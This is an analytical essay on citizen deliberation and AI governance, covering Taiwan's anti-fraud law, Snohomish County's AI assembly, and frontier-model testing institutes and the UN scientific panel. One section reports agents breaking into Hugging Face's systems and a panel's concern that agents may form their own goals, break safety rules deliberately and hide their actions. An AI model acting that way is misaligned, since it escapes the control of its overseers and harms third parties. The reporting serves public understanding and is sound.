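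Most of these majorities existed before the discussion, which made them slightly smaller. The first two rows are also hard to reconcile, because at least 71 percent of participants must have agreed both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should. The organisers had asked people to weigh one against the other, but the questionnaire let them choose both.

The discussion did change opinion on algorithms. More than a quarter of participants stopped supporting disclosure, which left the group almost evenly divided. The ministry's report gives no reason for the change.

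### Tracing the law back

Tang credits the participants with proposing digital signatures for advertisers, platform liability for investment scams, and slower connections to platforms that reject the liability rules. Tang says more than 85 percent were happy with the package and the rest could accept it. But the ministry reported no vote on such a package, and none of the survey questions it reported mentioned advertisers, compensation or slower connections. Some groups may have proposed these ideas in conversation, but the published figures don't show how many people agreed with them.

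**Advertiser verification.** Under the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024, platforms must verify the identity of advertisers and of whoever pays for the advertisement, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. A 2023 law already required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Earlier in the week that the participants met, Tang told visitors from an American think tank that the government would extend identity checks from political advertisements to all advertisements that year, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*.

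A platform that learns of a suspected scam must remove or block it within 24 hours, or it may have to compensate victims jointly with the scammer. Both rules had precedents for fraudulent investment advertisements. Since autumn 2023 the police had been able to demand the removal of such advertisements within 24 hours. Tang said that Facebook was already liable for victims' losses if it knowingly ran one, and that the government needed to do the same for "each and every harm".

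**Penalties.** The Act allows fines of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $7,000 to $345,000), compared with NT$120,000 for each breach under the 2023 measure. Participants strongly supported substantial fines, and some groups worried that a platform might earn more from breaking the rules than it would pay in fines. For serious violations, officials can also restrict traffic to a platform or block it. Tang recalls participants wanting to slow platforms' videos without censoring them. If that recollection is right, the power to block access goes further than participants wanted. They may also have contributed the idea of restricting traffic, which Tang had not mentioned to the visitors.

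The duty to disclose AI-generated likenesses in advertisements is the clause that most closely matches a survey question. Nearly 90 percent of respondents wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content, and the ministry said the clause met public expectations. It is unclear whether officials had planned the clause before March.

Tang also counts a law on digital signatures among the results. But Taipei Times (2024) reported that on 8 March, two weeks before the deliberation, Tang urged legislators to pass that bill.

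The deliberation therefore explains little of the Act's content, though it may explain some of its speed. The Cabinet approved the anti-fraud package on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), and the legislature passed the Act in July although no party held a majority. Tang says the sign of public support convinced the legislature. A cross-party result probably helped a minister argue for haste, but legislators had other reasons to hurry. They had passed the 2023 law without a deliberation, and fraud had kept growing. In April 2024, the legal scholar Lo (2024) was urging both sides to put rivalry aside and regulate platforms as the EU and Britain had.

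### What happened to the advertisements

The ministry named four companies that the Act covers: Google, Meta, TikTok and LY Corporation, which runs the messaging service LINE. The duty to verify advertisers took effect on 1 January 2025. In May the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million over two Facebook advertisements that did not show who had placed and paid for them. Over 2025 it fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations.

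The threat of fines mattered more than the fines themselves. Meta had asked for more time to comply with the 2023 rules, and regulators agreed but were dissatisfied with its subsequent actions. According to the Reuters investigation, regulators told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the total would exceed its profits in Taiwan and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to comply. A reporter who tried to place scam advertisements as a test could not do so in Taiwan or Singapore because both require verification (Taipei Times (2025)).

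The best-known measure of success is a 94 percent fall in impersonation scam advertisements, as detected by the Ministry of Digital Affairs' own scanning software. The ministry's performance report for 2025, *114年度施政績效報告*, shows that the software found 38,139 in the worst week of 2024 and an average of 2,278 a week in December 2025. Comparing a worst week with an average exaggerates the improvement but does not fully account for it. If a typical week in 2024 had half as many as the worst, the fall would still be 88 percent.

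Tang has called the problem "solved", which goes too far. In June 2025 the ministry had counted fewer than 1,000 fake celebrity advertisements a week (Taipei Times (2025)). If the June and December counts are comparable, the number had more than doubled by December. Reports of scam advertisements on Meta and Google under a scheme run with Taiwan's financial regulator rose by 7.1 percent in the first five months of 2025 (陳 (2025)), though people may have become better at spotting them. Meta says it removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan from March 2024 to mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Yang (2025) put the total at 7.8 million in December 2025, though the article's headline, *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan!*, inflates the number a hundredfold. Removals have therefore probably sped up, and scammers are still trying to advertise.

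It is also hard to say which measure worked. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements in markets such as Taiwan by up to 29 percent. Faster removal, the ministry's scanning and a public website for reporting scams presumably account for much of the rest of the decline. Some of the harm also moved abroad, because when verification blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries.

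### Objections and Tang's replies

Almost everyone opposes fraud, so deliberation achieves little by producing a large majority against it. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey*, nearly 95 percent of respondents thought scam groups produced false information often or daily. Tang replies that people who want scams stopped also say the government should not censor speech, so the participants had to find measures that respected both views. This is a fair description of the problem, but the survey did not ask people to choose between stopping scams and avoiding censorship.

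The ministry also had a strong interest in findings that supported the anti-fraud law. It commissioned the event, published the findings, was their main user and became the platforms' regulator under the Act. One survey question asked about stricter tests at an AI evaluation centre that the ministry had opened three months earlier. Tang told the visitors beforehand that the findings would go to the responsible department with the message that people across parties already wanted the law and that it should pass quickly.

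Tang answers, "These were not my ministerial ideas. They were people's ideas." To advance, an idea had to convince the nine other people at a table, and the software only helped them talk (Tang). This makes it unlikely that the ministry controlled what people said. Tang's answer is less convincing on whether the ministry framed the discussion, since the ministry commissioned the questions and had announced much of the policy before the deliberation began.

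The deliberation did better at avoiding capture by industry. The ministry met Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies about the findings on 17 April, after the participants had given their answers. In Hong Kong, by contrast, Meta's staff helped regulators draft a voluntary charter, and the company avoided compulsory verification of financial advertisers.

Taiwan's earlier online deliberations had uneven effects on law. In the best-known example, the vTaiwan process helped shape the rules for Uber in the mid-2010s, but the government had no duty to act on its conclusions. According to Wikiwand's *Digital democracy in Taiwan*, officials may take ideas from a government platform for public proposals into policy discussions, which is a weak commitment. The 2024 deliberation was not binding either, but it had the advantage that a minister had a bill to pass.

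Tang argues that governments learn very little about new dangers from elections, referendums and parliamentary debates, and that inviting people at random to deliberate makes it normal to discuss these dangers and shortens the time between a problem appearing and the state responding. Tang's example is a boy who rang a government hotline during the pandemic because he was embarrassed to wear a pink mask to school. Officials then wore pink masks at their press conference. The argument is strongest for dangers that officials have not noticed, but in this case they had been ordering platforms to take down fake advertisements for more than a year. Tang has since joined the political theorist Hélène Landemore in proposing a global citizens' assembly on AI.

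### The conflicts that remained

The ministry's list of participants' main concerns includes how officials would judge whether content was true and how they could avoid suppressing free speech. But the list does not show how many participants shared each concern or whether anyone objected to the proposals for these reasons, so legislators could not tell how serious the disagreement was.

The survey did not cover a value conflict in the Act. A platform may have to compensate victims if it leaves up a suspected scam for more than 24 hours, but it owes nothing to an honest advertiser it wrongly suspends while complying with the Act. Platforms will therefore tend to remove anything doubtful, and a shopkeeper whose account is suspended during a busy week loses sales. This may well be the right choice, given how much scam victims lose. A similar trade-off sharply divided Amsterdam's Participation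 Council and executive. The Taiwanese participants might also have been divided if the ministry had asked them how many honest advertisers a platform may suspend to stop one scam.

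## Snohomish County's citizens' assembly on government AI, 2026

Snohomish County, which has about 870,000 people and is next to Seattle in Washington State, gave a citizens' assembly three weekends in May and June 2026 to propose rules for the county government's own use of AI. The group was much smaller than the one consulted by Taiwan's ministry, whose participants had an afternoon and a questionnaire. The members voted on each proposal and passed 35. The county council has thanked them, but there is no sign yet that it has turned any of the proposals into rules.

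### Who called the assembly and who paid

County council members Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, sponsored the assembly. They had worked together since 2021 on a project to ease partisan division. According to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald, Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, was looking for places to try the method, and a centre run by two state universities suggested Nehring and Mead. In July 2025 the council voted 3–1 to go ahead.

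Five foundations donated the money, according to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Civic Marketplace, a company in government purchasing whose chief executive spoke to the assembly, sponsored the article.

*Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) quotes Jillian Youngblood, director of Civic Genius, as saying that a news investigation into officials' use of ChatGPT in nearby cities "kicked off" the assembly. Sanford worked on that investigation. The Herald dates it to late August 2025, a month after the council's vote, so it can't have prompted the vote, though it made the subject more urgent. Civic Genius had a method before it had a county or a subject, unlike the Danish Board of Technology, which started from a subject that Parliament would soon have to deal with.

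### From 15,000 letters to 29 votes

The organisers chose members by lottery, which is supposed to reduce the self-selection seen in Britain's GM debate, where anyone who cared enough could fill in a form. They mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, hoping to reach people without a permanent address. A program called Panel then drew a random but representative group, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The organisers balanced the group by age, gender, race and location, among other things. They provided childcare and paid each member $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour.

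Published accounts give the assembly's size as 40 or 29, depending on which stage they count. The organisers selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 helped to write the final recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for a public discussion, says that 40 residents deliberated, but that is the number selected. More than a quarter of those selected were missing by the end, so even if the original group mirrored the county, the final group may not have.

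Balancing by age and race also does little to correct for the fact that people with strong opinions are more likely to volunteer. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, joined because she was "very against AI". Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, hoped to help the county get the most out of it. People with no strong opinion had less reason to give up three weekends. Still, the volunteers' strong feelings ran in both directions, unlike those of most people who filled in the GM forms.

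### Three weekends

On the first weekend, members questioned speakers and went through a list of the AI tools the county already used. On the second, they acted out invented scenes, then wrote proposals and posted them on the classroom walls for comment. In one scene, a person having a heart attack called 911 and got an AI operator that did not recognize the urgency. Humans actually answer 911 calls in Snohomish County, using an AI tool called Cora to help them decide what to ask.

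On the third weekend, 6 and 7 June, members edited the proposals together and voted anonymously by phone, with the count shown on a big screen. Only one proposal passed unanimously. It would let the county use an AI tool only if the tool is "the best solution" given the scale of the problem and the tool's efficiency, accuracy and accountability. The software engineer and the people who wanted no AI at all could both vote for it because it does not specify who judges which solution is best.

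Other proposals that passed would require humans to always make the final decision. If an algorithm's result harmed a resident, an employee would have to check it by hand and offer an appeal. The county would tell residents immediately when they were dealing with an AI system, disclose when staff had used AI to answer an email, and give people legal recourse if their data leaked.

### What an 80 percent rule does

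A proposal needed 80 percent of the vote to pass, which meant 24 of the 29 members voting, so any six could block it. One proposal would have told the county to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace "an entire department or position class". It got 23 votes (79 percent), one short of passing.

A margin that small is almost no evidence about the county as a whole. If exactly 80 percent of residents would back a proposal after three weekends of study, a perfectly random group of 29 would pass it only about 46 percent of the time, because the group would often include six or more opponents by chance. If 90 percent of residents would back it, the group would pass it about 94 percent of the time, and if 70 percent would, about 9 percent of the time. The rule is quite good at identifying proposals with overwhelming support, but it can't distinguish 79 percent support from 80 percent.

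The case for a high bar is that it makes people look for wording others can accept. Mackey Guenther, one of the facilitators, said the process "really forces them to find compromise". A high bar also gives a council a list that is easier to act on, since few voters will object to something four-fifths of a mixed group wanted.

However, a high bar favours whatever happens if a proposal fails. The limit on replacing staff failed although more than three-quarters of the assembly wanted it, so the county stays free to replace staff. The same rule would have changed the Warnock committee's advice on embryo research. Thirteen of its 16 members, just over 80 percent, accepted research on spare embryos, but only nine accepted creating embryos for research, so that recommendation would have failed.

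The organisers dealt with much of this problem by publishing a second list. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* reports that the final report also contained several dozen proposals with between 50 and 80 percent support. Sanford and New America give a total of "more than 50", which is hard to reconcile with that unless the total was well above 50. Either way, the council can see that the staffing proposal had a large majority, which a Danish consensus report would not have shown. An anonymous count does not show why six people objected, but Rhodes gave one reason, that the county could hardly justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that does their work.

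### Fifteen percent or five

One small group proposed that the county should stop using an AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15 percent. Others thought that was too lenient and suggested about 5 percent. In a system that handles 2,000 applications a year, a 15 percent limit would allow up to 300 mistakes and a 5 percent limit up to 100. More evidence would help members estimate the consequences of each mistake, but not decide how many mistakes residents should accept for a faster service.

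Either limit also needs a definition of error. The first version of Amsterdam's welfare software wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of Dutch applicants and 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants. By that measure, it would have met a 15 percent limit for Dutch applicants but not for non-Dutch applicants. But in both groups, at least a third of the people it flagged were flagged wrongly, which is far above either limit.

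A single limit on error rates would not suit every tool. An error rate of 5 percent may be fine in software that helps train employees but would be alarming in software that prompts a 911 operator. The audit proposal that won more than 95 percent of the vote calls for audits of accuracy, reliability, efficiency and transparency as often as a system's risk requires, but it sets no limit on error rates.

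The members left much of the rest to a new "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and plan the audits. The assembly could agree on who should decide more easily than on the numbers. This division of labour is sensible because the board could look at one system at a time and continue after the assembly had ended. But employees would help oversee tools that they or their colleagues use. The county could cap their share of the seats, as British law does for specialists at the fertility regulator.

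### The question they were given

Members wrote their own proposals, and Youngblood told The Herald that they would "start with a blank page", but the organisers had already written the question. Before the assembly, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* described the question as how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient", which assumes that the county will use it. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to "basically just stop everything", said she came to understand that this was not an option.

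The list of AI tools the county already used included Microsoft Copilot, Flock Safety licence plate cameras and Cora. One member asked why the members were there if the county was already using all this, and Moralez complained that officials had made many of the decisions without residents' input. Members could still set conditions on existing tools, as they did by demanding audits. But none of the recommendations that reporters quoted would remove a particular tool, although the licence plate cameras were an obvious candidate for a debate about limits because they record people who have never dealt with the county.

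The sharpest dispute over scope was about the environment. Rhodes said the facilitators were "very dismissive" and steered the group back on topic whenever someone raised the effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote a separate list of environmental proposals in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to attach it as an appendix. The assembly still covered the environment to some extent. One acted scene was about a new data centre, and KNKX names environmental impacts among the themes of the 35 recommendations.

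Youngblood replied that facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls directly. A group with 40 hours needs a boundary, and a question about the county's own use of AI does not naturally include where companies put their buildings. The argument about control is weaker. *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) reported on 25 June, less than three weeks after the final vote, that the council had paused data centre development for at least six months. Nothing links the pause to the assembly, but it shows that the county could act on the issue and that the members who wanted to discuss it had picked one the council was about to face.

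### Keeping county staff away

The speakers included university professors, people from AI companies, a city council member who also works for Dell Technologies, and a former prime minister of Norway who was visiting at the time. No county employee spoke. The county executive's office, which runs the administration, told KNKX it kept its staff away to protect the independence of the process. Several members asked why they couldn't hear from the people they were writing rules for, and Nehring said he had recommended sending someone from the IT department.

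The worry was reasonable, because staff who have bought a system and rely on it tend to defend it, and residents may defer to the only people present who know how it works. Amsterdam's officials presented their software to the Participation Council themselves, and the two sides never trusted each other.

But this had a serious drawback, because hardly anyone else knew the answers. Mead admitted that most elected officials, himself included, have little idea how government is using AI. So the members wrote rules for work that no one had described to them, and gave those rules to a council that knew little more than they did. An employee could have told them, for example, whether Copilot finishing a sentence counts as using AI to answer an email, and how many emails a disclosure rule would then cover. Mead expected some of the ideas to be "crazy and unimplementable".

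The protection was also uneven, because it kept out public employees but let in speakers whose companies sell to governments. There is no sign that these speakers softened the recommendations, which mostly restrict what the county can do. The planned evaluation had a similar weakness, since FIDE North America, which was to judge the process, had also advised on its design.

The Danish conferences had a better solution. They heard experts in public but let them correct only the facts in the panel's report. Snohomish could have done the same with its IT staff, and the members would have kept full control of the votes.

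### What the council has done

The council had passed a resolution supporting the process and agreed to receive the recommendations. According to the Herald's editorial, the council would also say, after public hearings, which proposals it planned to adopt, which it did not, and why. That is a stronger commitment than most lay panels get. For example, a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland had 40 members and produced 20 proposals, but the university that organised it could not enact them.

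According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, members presented their report to the council on 8 July 2026, and the council thanked them. Later that month, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition of their work. Mead had said in June that the council probably could not pass everything, but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed the recommendations away.

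There is no sign since then of an adopted rule, an oversight board or the promised list of reasons. New America's notice for its discussion on 2 November, with Mead and Nehring among the speakers, mentions the 35 recommendations but no decision on any of them. This is weak evidence, because an event notice need not list everything a council has done, but the sponsors would probably have advertised creating the country's first such board on a citizens' assembly's advice. The council may yet act, since four months is not long for a county to draft a law.

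If the county adopts the assembly's recommendations, some will be better evidence of the assembly's influence than others. Many governments are adopting rules that tell people when they are dealing with AI or keep a human in charge of decisions, and Snohomish might have done so without an assembly. A board that gives ordinary residents a say over each system is much less common, and the county probably would not have created one if the 29 people had not asked for it.

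## Frontier AI: scientific panels, testing institutes and a proposed global assembly

Snohomish County can refuse to buy an AI system, but neither it nor most national governments can stop a company from releasing a more capable one. At the end of 2026, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, mostly decide for themselves when to release them. Britain and the United States have institutes that test some models before release, but neither can delay a release. The European Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer, but only under EU law. The White House has no formal veto, but it has asked companies to hold models back, and they have complied at least once.

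### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers check whether a new model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they try to get round the model's safeguards. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Institutes in several other countries use its testing software, Inspect.

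The institute depends on the companies' goodwill because no law obliges developers to hand over their models or wait for its test results. According to Wired-Gov, a Commons committee was worried in May 2024 by suggestions that the institute could not get some developers' models before release.

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new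 AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The institute regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped its request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

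The American request had some basis, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software is a danger to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs. But a delay of 17 days could easily have made the British pre-release test too late to be useful. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group want Europe to avoid this kind of dependence. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November, they recommended that Europe build the capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it.

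Voluntary access also gives companies leverage, even if none tries to use it, because the institute may lose access to the next model if it publishes a damning result. That gives it a reason to soften its findings, though there is no sign that it has. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

Ministers have steered the UK's AI Security Institute more openly. When they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, they said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government was entitled to choose what its researchers study, but its choice left out the kind of harm that Amsterdam's software caused and that drafters moved off the compulsory list in the EU's code of practice.

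### What Parliament found missing

In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. These include the lack of powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment, and the lack of compulsory incident reporting. The committee emphasised that the institute is not a regulator. If the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees, the company does not have to act. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could only appeal to developers not to release systems they could not adequately control.

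The first gap the committee lists is the lack of a definition of acceptable harm. The institute's researchers can measure a risk but cannot decide how much of it to accept. The committee concluded that the government should make this decision, informed by experts and accountable to Parliament.

New powers would help less than they seem to, because the companies that build most of the leading models are headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but in September the obstacle was the American government, and a British statute would have left OpenAI and Anthropic facing contradictory demands from two governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the institute less dependent on early access by having it also set standards for private testing firms and research how to verify companies'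 claims about how they developed and tested their AI. This work would be useful but would not stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The American centre

The American counterpart was founded under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre's director lost the job in April within days of being hired, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

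The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

This looks like capture by a sponsor, but the evidence is uneven. The claim about the reporting line rests on two anonymous sources. A small office that keeps losing its director might stop publishing without anyone ordering it to. Some people also think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Still, readers outside government can no longer check its work, so they could not tell if the White House or the industry had altered a finding. By contrast, the old Office of Technology Assessment had a board split evenly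 between the parties and published its reports.

Companies also submit models voluntarily in the United States. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order covers the models most capable of cyberattacks and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). It also created classified benchmarks for advanced models (Mullick, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, 2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

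The administration's informal influence goes further. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that officials had begun deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. It also reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts can be true, since a company that wants the government's goodwill may treat a request as an instruction.

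If the White House can in practice delay a release, it is a stronger check than the British institute. But it applies no published criteria and gives no reasons that a court, a rival or a voter could examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. Keeping individual test questions secret is sensible, because a developer could train a model to answer them, but secrecy is much harder to justify for the framework for deciding who tests what.

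### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has an expert body that is more independent of governments but has no power over any model. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, following a commitment at its 2024 Summit of the Future. The Assembly appointed 40 members from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the EU's code of practice, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on emerging issues. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe what a rule might achieve but cannot tell governments to adopt one. It does not cover military uses.

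Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and each cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel does not need government approval, so it is faster and its findings are harder for governments to water down, but governments also have less reason to feel bound by them. Developing countries had wanted a modest role in guiding the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed it.

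Oweke also points out that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution, which did not establish how the panel would get its rules of procedure. Member states decide the climate panel's rules, which cover conflicts of interest. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's technology office to run the AI panel's secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, which the UN says only supports the panel and does not direct its science.

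### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident over the summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the findings, which the panel released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York.

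The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had warned that this could happen when a system has a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it do so. All three conditions were present in the breach. The panel offered two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and better security would fix that. The more worrying one is that current training methods may lead agents to form their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they do. Such agents might also learn to plan around better security.

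The panel carefully presented a risk that nobody can yet quantify. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control. The brief came out quickly by the standards of expert bodies, though in an unedited version, and briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

The panel found it hard to keep strictly to the ban on prescribing policy. The brief reviews practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders examine them. One member, Qinghua Lu, went further in the press release, writing that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Three weeks later the British government announced it would look at ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The timing is consistent with the panel having influenced that decision, but ministers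 also had the breach itself to respond to, so the panel probably did little more than support an idea already in circulation.

### Ties to AI funders

Four days after the brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article's headline is *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, but the UN's press release on the brief contains no such acknowledgement. In it, the UN calls the members independent experts and states that it does not review or approve their findings. "Conflicts" could mean that the UN accepted that somebody had behaved improperly, or only that members have outside interests, as most experts do.

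A tie to a donor is also weaker than a salary from a company, and it is unclear which way it would bias members. Some of the companies' early donors also fund research into the dangers of AI. The brief was hard on OpenAI's safeguards, which counts against the idea that the panel was protecting the company. Shared funders may have a subtler effect, leading members to share assumptions about which dangers matter most. Testing this would require comparing the panel's choice of topics with what other experts think important, and one brief is not enough to judge.

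According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Publishing every member's interests, as the European Commission does for its own scientific panel, would let readers judge how much these ties matter.

Bengio, the panel's co-chair, recently wrote an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving, according to *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026). He is free to do this in a personal capacity, but a company criticised in the panel's next brief can now reply that he had already made up his mind.

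### Company heads call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly. He promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to his company's systems, much like an employee's. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also called on the US government to back an international slowdown.

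In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Tang think that calls to slow down may be sincere and still change nothing, because no company wants to slow down alone, and neither does the US or Chinese government. The race between companies and the race between the two countries help to sustain each other, since American companies and officials argue against binding rules by warning that China would win.

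Later that month Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor the pact. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making these choices in private. She cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. She also quotes Altman's view that "some bad things happening" is acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits and for giving people agency. His position on how to weigh harm against freedom is defensible, but the people who would be harmed have had no part in choosing it.

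### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a "stag hunt", a game theory problem that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone helps, but each could instead chase a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them would prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase the hare.

Suppose two AI companies each choose between racing and pacing, which means slowing down enough to make their models safe. The table shows the first company's gains, in invented units.

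| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company paces | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company is sure its rival will pace, it should pace too, because 4 is better than 3. If it is sure the rival will race, it should race, because 2 is better than 0. When it is unsure, let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

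Trust gets harder to sustain as the number of companies grows. If the company has four rivals and a single racer would spoil the slowdown, it should pace only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all four will. If each rival is independently 90 percent likely to pace, the chance that all four will is about 66 percent, which is just below the threshold. At 95 percent each, the chance rises to about 81 percent, and the company should pace. A small increase in trust can therefore change everyone's behaviour without coercion, which is the core of Landemore and Tang's argument.

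The argument depends on a shared slowdown (4) being worth more than racing alone (3). If racing alone were worth 5, because the winner could dominate an industry or a military rival, a company would do better to race no matter what its rival did. That is the prisoner's dilemma, and assuring each company that the other will slow down would not solve it. Landemore and Tang reply that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. This is plausible to anyone who thinks the danger is large. An executive or general who thinks it is small, or who expects the lead to last, faces a prisoner's dilemma.

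### An assembly as a witness

Landemore and Tang argue that for companies and governments to trust each other, somebody must verify that each developer is keeping its pace, and a witness whom all sides believe must vouch for it. The evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised to admit could do part of the verification. But the companies engage them and write the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

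The idea builds on *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), which argued for bringing in randomly chosen citizens. Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus had already asked Congress for an AI regulator like the one for drugs.

**Competence.** A lay assembly could not tell for itself whether a company had trained a more powerful model than it admitted. It would have to rely on technical evaluators, and a sceptical government would be more reassured by mixed teams of evaluators from rival countries than by the assembly. The members would be much better suited to setting the thresholds, which Landemore and Tang rightly don't want companies to do. They would need more technical help than the Snohomish members got, since nobody from the county explained how it used AI.

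The United States has classified benchmarks, and for 17 days it would not let even a close ally test new models. It is very unlikely to show the same models to a global assembly of a hundred people chosen by lottery, some of them from China. The assembly could instead agree public limits in advance and leave inspectors with security clearance to report whether a model had crossed them. It would then have to rely on the inspectors' findings.

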